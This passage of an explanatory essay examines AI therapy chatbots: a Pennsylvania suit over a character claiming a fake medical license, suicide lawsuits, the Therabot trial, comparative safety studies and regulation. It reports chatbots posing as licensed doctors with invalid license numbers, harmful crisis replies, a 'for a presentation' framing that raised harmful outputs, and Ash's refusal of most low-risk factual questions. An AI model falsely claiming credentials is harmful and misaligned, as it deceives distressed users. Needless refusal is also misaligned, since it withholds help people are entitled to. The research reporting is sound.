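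The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a license in Pennsylvania, and gave a license number that the state says is invalid.

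These are the state's allegations, and the suit does not claim that the character hurt anyone. The law lets the state seek an injunction without showing an individual injury. Character.AI has long displayed notices that its characters are not real people. But a patient who doubts a doctor's credentials would ask about them, and the state says this character answered with a false license number.

The problem extends beyond one company. White (2026) writes in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* that in June 2026 reporters for Spotlight PA got chatbots on five websites to claim Pennsylvania medical licenses. This fits Jacobson's account of how a foundation model plays a therapist. The model continues its assigned role, and psychiatrists have licenses in most of the stories it learned from.

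### What the cases prove

Conversation logs are strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence of why someone died, because suicide usually has several causes and nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot. Jacobson says "contributed", which is a weaker claim than "caused" but still means the chatbot made a difference.

The deaths also involved different products from the prompted therapy apps Jacobson was criticizing when he mentioned suicides. Setzer used a companion app and Raine used a general-purpose chatbot. The Pennsylvania case involves a chatbot posing as a clinician, but no reported injury. The cases make Jacobson's claim plausible, especially because Garcia's complaint includes therapist characters. But none has yet produced a finding that a chatbot contributed to a death.

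### The base-rate objection

Insel thinks the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. He estimates that 160 million people worldwide seek psychological support from ChatGPT, and writes that no one should be surprised that some die by suicide when so many users are distressed. He adds that about half of people who die by suicide were being treated for a mental disorder, and that few would blame the treatment.

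A rough calculation supports him. More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, or about 9 per 100,000. If ChatGPT had no effect and its 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 70,000 such deaths among them each year. Its users are not representative of the world's population, so the true number could be much higher or lower. In either case, 33 lawsuits cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the total.

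The same calculation is little reassurance for OpenAI. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, and almost none of those deaths would stand out. A 1% reduction would save about as many people, without anyone knowing who they were.

The objection also does not excuse a dangerous reply. A hospital cannot defend a wrong prescription by pointing to how sick its patients are, even though it can lose many patients and still give good care. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues likewise call even rare harmful replies unacceptable in a crisis. If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate sent one message a week and 0.35% of the replies were harmful, the rate for GPT-5 nano, 4,200 people would receive a harmful reply every week. Developers can work to reduce that number without knowing whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause.

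Nobody has yet published the data needed to show how chatbots affect people at risk of suicide. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading because many people turn to a chatbot when they are already in distress. Researchers could randomly assign people at high risk to a chatbot that keeps talking, one that hands them over to a crisis worker, or usual care. Most trials would have too few deaths to compare, so researchers would have to measure suicide attempts, emergency visits and suicidal thoughts, and check whether people who were offered a crisis line called it.

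Companies could study many more people by giving each safety update to a random group of users first. With users' consent, researchers could then link their accounts to hospital and death records. Answering Insel's question requires both OpenAI's conversation data and health services' records of outcomes.

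## Purpose-built and tested systems as the alternative

Jacobson wants AI therapy to go ahead, but built and tested differently. In his interview with Hepburn, he compared three ways of making a language model act as a therapist, which differ in how deeply they change the model.

Jacobson thinks a prompt alone is probably the least effective approach, and says retrieval-augmented generation, which adds passages from chosen documents, is similar. Neither changes the model itself. His own team uses fine-tuning, which alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine which word it is likely to produce next. The training software takes a message and an expert's reply, measures how likely the model was to write that reply, and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more likely. After enough examples, the model tends to answer as the expert would, even without being instructed to.

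Suppose a man writes that he skipped a party because everyone would have stared at him. A prompted model may only console him, even if it has a textbook passage on social anxiety to draw on. Jacobson wants Therabot to explain exposure, in which people face what they fear until they learn they can tolerate the distress. It would then help the man start with something easy, such as greeting a neighbor, and work up to a party.

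This reasoning is plausible, but the ranking leaves out the quality of the underlying model. A strong recent model with a careful prompt might do better than a weaker one that experts have fine-tuned.

### How the team trained Therabot

Jacobson's team found that a fine-tuned model's quality depends on its training examples. The team first trained Therabot on internet forums, which led to despairing replies. It then tried recordings used to teach student therapists. Therapists in these recordings mostly listen, so the model learned to say "mm-hmm", and only about one reply in ten was acceptable. Finally, the team wrote its own dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy, after which about nine in ten replies were acceptable.

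More than 100 people have worked on Therabot, Jacobson told Hepburn. He told Dartmouth News that the 90% figure came from evaluations done more than two years before the trial results appeared, and that it gave the team the confidence to run the trial. However, the team graded its own model, and one poor reply in ten is a lot in a long conversation. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so at that rate each would have received about 26 replies that fell short of good practice.

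Accounts of the underlying model differ. Jacobson told Hepburn that the trial used adapted versions of Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available foundation models. In August 2026, Valley News reported that Heinz said the team had trained its own model from scratch. The team may have built a new model since the trial, or the phrase may refer to the training data, which the team wrote itself.

If Therabot runs on a fine-tuned foundation model, that model also learned from the internet stories about bad therapists that Jacobson warns about. Fine-tuning makes the model less likely to imitate those therapists but doesn't erase what it learned.

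Jacobson also said that his team switches to newer models as they appear, and that training them on the same data keeps their behavior similar. If he is right, the trial's results should largely apply to later versions. But the trial tested only the versions in use at the time, so the team would have to check whether the results still hold.

### The 2025 trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes the trial, on which Jacobson was the senior author. The team recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The team randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without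 prompts for another four. Both groups filled in symptom questionnaires at four and eight weeks.

After four weeks, scores on the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the control group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Dartmouth publicized the result as a 51% average reduction in symptoms. But the control group improved more than half as much as the Therabot group, so the 3.7-point difference between them at eight weeks is a better measure of what Therabot added. That difference is smaller than the five-point fall that Heinz and colleagues treat as clinically meaningful, although the Therabot group's average fall was larger.

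For the other conditions, The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups relative to the usual spread in scores; by convention, 0.8 is large. Therabot's effect on anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and its effect on weight concerns was 0.82 and then 0.63. These estimates are imprecise because each condition affected only part of an already small sample. The eight-week effect on weight concerns could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07, which is almost nothing, to 1.18.

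Participants rated their working alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, close to published ratings from outpatient psychotherapy. Use ranged from 1 to 1,557 messages.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave unplanned medical advice. They made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages from participants, but if each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that staff corrected. Staff read replies only after Therabot had sent them, so they could contact a participant about bad advice but couldn't block it.

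### What the trial leaves open

The trial compared Therabot with a waitlist, so it shows whether people do better with Therabot than without it. Nobody was assigned to use ChatGPT or see a therapist, so the trial cannot show how Therabot compares with either. When Jacobson told Dartmouth News that the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", he was comparing them with other studies, whose patients and procedures differed.

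Participants also knew which group they were in. People given a new treatment may expect to feel better and rate themselves accordingly, while people on a waitlist may be disappointed. The Mental Elf criticizes the paper for saying little about this, or about the roughly 27% of participants who were already receiving other treatment. It adds that about 60% of all participants had at least a bachelor's degree and that people who volunteer for such a study are probably open to AI.

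Pooled results from other chatbots suggest that Therabot's effects may shrink in larger trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression and found an effect of 0.40. Across eight studies of anxiety, the effect was 0.03, practically zero, compared with Therabot's 0.84. Small first trials often overestimate effects, though Therabot may be better than those chatbots.

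The benefits may also fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 18 chatbot trials that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. The Therabot trial ended after two months.

Staff also read every message, so the trial tested a chatbot together with an attentive research team. Participants may have benefited from that attention, and it certainly made them safer. When the results came out, Heinz told Dartmouth News that no generative AI agent, which includes his own, was ready to operate "fully autonomously" in mental health.

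Jacobson's evidence about rival products is weaker than his evidence about Therabot. His team's tests of foundation models were informal or involved models that are now old, and he has given no figures to compare them with Therabot. His lab built Therabot, ran the trial and decided which replies needed correcting. Participants reported their own symptoms, which limits how much the researchers' hopes could have influenced the main results, but independent researchers have not yet repeated the trial.

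Jacobson's financial interest has grown since then. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the team hoped to get regulatory clearance to market Therabot directly to people without access to conventional therapy. A year later, Dartmouth News credited Jacobson with recruiting managers for Therabot Labs and arranging sublicenses and funding.

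Jacobson has responded to such doubts with more testing. He has said he wanted a larger trial before any release, and by July 2026 several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth. He told Hepburn that one area of study is substance use disorders. The public still cannot use Therabot, and Heinz told Valley News that he couldn't say when, or whether, it would reach the market. Jacobson has so far followed his own advice, at some cost to his company. Meanwhile, less careful developers have used the name. Valley News found two unrelated products called Therabot, a subscription wellness app and a GPT-4 tool that analyzes chat logs for relationship problems. People who read about the trial and search for the chatbot may find one of those instead.

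To settle whether Jacobson's method is better, researchers would have to randomly assign patients with the same diagnosis to Therabot or to a current general-purpose model with a good therapy prompt, and give both groups the same crisis safeguards and monitoring. Any difference in outcomes would then come from the models and how their developers trained them. More waitlist trials would not settle the question because they compare Therabot with no treatment, not with another chatbot.

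### Comparisons of specialized and general systems

The closest thing to such a trial found little difference between a purpose-built therapy app and a general chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 44 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no chatbot. The two chatbot groups were meant to complete nine sessions over three weeks. Depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety or well-being.

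This result is limited evidence against specialized systems because ChatMind's developers adapted a general model through prompts and surrounding software, and Kuta and colleagues do not describe any fine-tuning. Jacobson believes a prompt adds little, which would explain why ChatMind did about as well as ChatGPT. The trial does count against any suggestion that ordinary ChatGPT conversations are useless for mild depression.

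The trial comparing ChatMind with ChatGPT was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either chatbot. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Both groups improved by less than 3.3 points, the smallest change that Kuta and colleagues think matters to patients. Therabot's advantage over its waitlist was slightly larger than that, but its users were clinically ill and had more room to improve, so comparing the two trials can't show which chatbot works better.

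Suhas and colleagues tested whether general models can deliver particular techniques. They used 250 scenes from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients relive a memory in detail and stay with the distress, so soothing them at the wrong moment defeats the purpose. Four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, replied to each scene, and three other AI models graded the replies.

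Most of the models kept interrupting patients to tell them to breathe slowly or notice the room, and more than a third of the replies from three of the models contained the words "you are safe". Gemini mistook memories for live emergencies in 49 cases. When a patient recalled being held hostage, it told the patient to obey the authorities at the scene. Sonnet did much better and usually kept the focus on the memory.

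These findings support Jacobson's view that a warm, fluent reply can be bad treatment. They also concern exposure, one of the methods he wants Therabot to use. But the study did not test a purpose-built system, so it cannot show that Therabot would do better. Suhas and colleagues blame the models' safety training, though they did not compare any model with a version without it. The graders also disagreed widely about which replies were therapeutically appropriate. One grader's scores averaged 0.52 out of 1 and another's averaged 0.90.

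In the same study, all four general models did well on 146 exercises in which a therapist helps a client challenge an unhelpful thought, scoring between 0.93 and 0.96 with a detailed prompt. Challenging such thoughts is a core technique of the therapy Therabot delivers. When the researchers added a mention of self-harm to some of the exercises, Sonnet often finished the task and then asked about the client's safety. They scored this as interference, but many clinicians would want a therapist to ask.

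Suhas and colleagues also cite work in which specialization did harm. In one study, general models corrected biased thinking better than dedicated therapy chatbots on 67% of the measures. In another, fine-tuning models on medical material made it easier for hostile users to get unsafe answers. Jacobson's method therefore needs its own safety tests, however good the dialogues are.

The best results for a specialized system come from its maker. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. Ash resembles Therabot in design. Slingshot trained its model on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then fine-tuned it on experts' annotations. The researchers sent Ash and six general models 30 prompts on dangerous subjects, 100 times each, and an AI model judged whether the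 replies were harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies on suicide and self-harm | On eating disorders | On substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% | 24.5% |

Ash's lead on the suicide test narrowed when the researchers added "This is for a presentation." Its rate of harmful replies rose to 10%, compared with 13% for GPT-5 and 10.5% for Gemini. Every model scored close to 100% on two other tests, one of plainly unsafe requests and one of attempts to get around the safeguards.

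The researchers tested all the models without instructions or the safeguards used in finished products, so the percentages do not measure what a ChatGPT user would see. All six general models are also older than the leading ones at the end of 2026.

Caution also has a drawback. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions about suicide, such as how many Americans die that way each year, while the GPT-5 models always answered. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect either good judgment or indiscriminate avoidance.

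The second part of the study examined 20,000 real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model screened them for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the conversations it flagged that Ash's separate risk classifier had missed. The clinicians confirmed a risk in 80 of them. In 77 of those, Ash itself had pointed the user to crisis services. In the other three, the users had talked about self-harm and Ash had not given them this information.

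This result is reassuring about Ash but less so about classifiers. The classifier had caught 456 of the flagged conversations, so even if all of them were real cases, it missed about 15%. Jacobson told Hepburn that future Therabot trials will rely more heavily on classifiers, though people will still oversee the system. The Ash result suggests that this oversight should include reading a random sample of the messages the classifiers don't flag.

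Clinicians also read 600 conversations picked at random. Six involved a risk, and Ash gave crisis information in all six. Six cases are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, and the researchers had no ChatGPT conversations to compare them with. The study measured only safety, so it cannot show whether Ash helps people get better.

### How the rules treat tested and untested tools

Jacobson wants developers to have a clear way to prove that a product is safe and effective, and he has called for a new body to oversee them. In November 2025, he testified before the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but doesn't approve products. Nine months later, according to Valley News, no federal agency had settled who oversees AI therapy.

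Under these conditions, testing puts a company at a disadvantage. Suhas and colleagues cite an analysis of 95,731 Android apps that probably qualify as medical devices. It found no verifiable sign of authorization in the United States or the European Union for 95% of them. Woebot Health, which had sought FDA approval for an older kind of therapy chatbot, closed its consumer app in 2025. Its founder blamed the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements and the arrival of language models that it had not decided how to regulate.

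Heinz doubts that the FDA will ever approve Therabot. He told Valley News that the agency is used to products that stay fixed, like drugs, while tools like his keep changing. If a team replaces its underlying model, the approved version would soon be out of date. But exempting such products from review would let a developer replace a tested chatbot with an untested one. A regulator could instead approve a set of tests that each new version must pass.

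States have mostly regulated who provides therapy rather than how well a tool performs. Illinois bans AI therapy whether or not a trial supports it, which is why Jacobson complains that the law stifles development. In New Hampshire, State Senator Howard Pearl tried to treat AI mental-health tools as unlicensed practice, partly to get around a federal order discouraging states from regulating AI directly. Interested parties couldn't agree, and the bill went to a study committee.

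Vermont's H.816, signed in June 2026, allows patients to receive mental-health advice written by AI only after a licensed clinician has checked it, according to Valley News. This is stricter than the supervision in the Therabot trial, where staff read the replies afterward. The requirement would also rule out one of Therabot's main uses. According to The Star, participants wrote to it about insomnia in the middle of the night, and few clinicians would be awake to approve an answer. As Valley News describes it, the law treats tools that have passed a trial the same as tools that haven't, so a clinician could read a suggestion from an untested app and pass it on, but Therabot could not reply to a patient on its own.
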